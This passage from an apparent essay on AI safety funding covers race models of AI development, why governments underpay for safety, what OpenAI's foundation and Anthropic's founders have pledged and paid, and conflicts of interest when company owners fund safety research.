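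He finds that the contest for the prize adds more to the risk than each laboratory's bearing only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 per cent in a version where racing carries a 25 per cent risk. The contest explains less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65 per cent in the first version and 44 per cent in the second. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule does, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

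Paying for safety research could still make a race less likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. It finds that faster progress on safety and greater danger both favour holding back over racing. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can occur, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

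Firms also need to know what their rivals are doing. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop too. When they can't observe each other well, each waits for another to stop first. Part of a safety budget might therefore be better spent on monitoring than on research.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence from real people. Players who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Because the game was simplified, the result is only suggestive of how a laboratory's board would behave. If it carries over, a voluntary safety budget is most at risk in the company that has fallen behind.

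### Why governments also pay too little

Governments could correct these failures, but they also have reasons to underpay. Countries, like companies, can benefit from safety that others pay for, as Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, explains in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

A large country has less excuse to free-ride than a small one because it receives more of the benefit. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and reduces the risk by an amount worth $10 billion to the world, with the benefit shared among countries in proportion to their output. Australia produces roughly 1.6 per cent of world output, so its benefit is $160 million and it has no reason to pay alone. The United States produces about 26 per cent, so its benefit is $2.6 billion and it should go ahead by itself. But it would reject any programme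 that returned less than about $4 to the world per dollar spent.

Leigh adds that future generations have the most to lose from extinction but can't vote, bargain or buy insurance. Politicians also get little credit for a disaster that never happens, and a single voter gains almost nothing from studying the danger. Governments understood pandemics far better than they understand advanced AI, but Leigh points out that many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests in early 2020, despite the warnings from SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks.

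He proposes investing in "survival capital", which covers institutions, monitoring, safeguards and international agreements. This concept is close to safety capacity. The lecture cites Jones's uncorrected estimates, but the argument that governments spend too little does not depend on them.

### What owners have promised and what they have paid

Owners can give money away even when their companies make losses, because their shares may be worth billions. A pledge is only a promise to give. A donor who transfers shares to a charitable fund can't take them back, but can often still advise the fund on when and where to give. A research group can't use the money to hire anyone until the fund makes it a grant. Adding pledges, transfers and grants together would count the same money several times.

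The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become one of the largest funders. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation held about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It also said the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which means protecting society from the risks of AI.

The announcement did not divide the $25 billion between the two areas. If half of it went to AI resilience over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. If a tenth went to AI resilience over 25 years, it would be $100 million a year.

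The early grants were much smaller. In December 2025, the foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 non-profit organisations, mostly for community work rather than research on AI risks. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million, or 0.03 per cent of $25 billion, to the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute set up. That promise should not count as a payment from the foundation, because OpenAI made it.

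Anthropic's co-founders have promised a larger share of their wealth. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of them had pledged to donate 80 per cent of it. He also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those donations. He presented the pledges as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth, so a founder could keep the pledge by giving the full amount to malaria prevention and none to AI safety.

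The amount that reaches AI safety would depend on the donors. For a founder with shares worth $10 billion, the pledge would cover $8 billion. If she gave a tenth of that to AI safety over 20 years, it would receive $40 million a year, or $20 million if the share price halved before she sold. Founders and employees also usually have to wait some months after a company goes public before they can sell, so a listing does not lead to grants immediately.

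Anthropic's third-quarter results include a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, the clearest sign that money has begun to move. Such a charge can cover shares as well as cash, and it doesn't show which causes will benefit. Given what happened to OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge, it seems wise not to count the money until the grants are made.

### Funders with a stake in the companies

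Donations from these owners would also make safety researchers dependent on people whose wealth comes from the companies they study. Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in OpenAI's main product and the company loses a tenth of its value. A foundation with a $130 billion stake would lose $13 billion, far more than any research grant. The foundation could influence research without suppressing any findings, by favoring projects that make products better, and researchers who hoped for another grant might avoid awkward questions.

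Medicine offers some evidence that this happens. In a 2017 review of drug and medical device studies, Lundh and colleagues found that those with industry sponsors were about a third more likely to reach conclusions favourable to the product. AI safety has fewer agreed methods than drug testing, so a funder may have even more influence over what researchers measure.

The best reply is that few other sources of money are as large. Even existing funders have some ties to the industry. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety. A research group that refused money from anyone with shares in an AI company would have to turn down many of the field's main supporters.

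How much an owner's interests conflict with safety also depends on the question. Someone with billions in AI shares would lose them, and probably his life, in a catastrophe, so he has a strong reason to pay for research to prevent one. The conflict is greater when a test might delay a release or show that a rival's model is safer.

Donors can reduce the problem by selling their shares early and diversifying, so that they lose little if one AI company's value falls. They can also give the money to trustees they can't dismiss, and make grants long enough that researchers don't have to worry about the next one. The OpenAI Foundation would find the first step hardest, because selling too many shares could weaken its control of OpenAI, and that control might do more for safety than its grants.

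Owners' money seems best suited to research that outsiders can check, such as published methods for detecting deception. Public bodies should pay for the tests used to decide whether a company may release a model. A 1 per cent levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue might raise less than their owners could donate, but the owners would have no say in who received the money.
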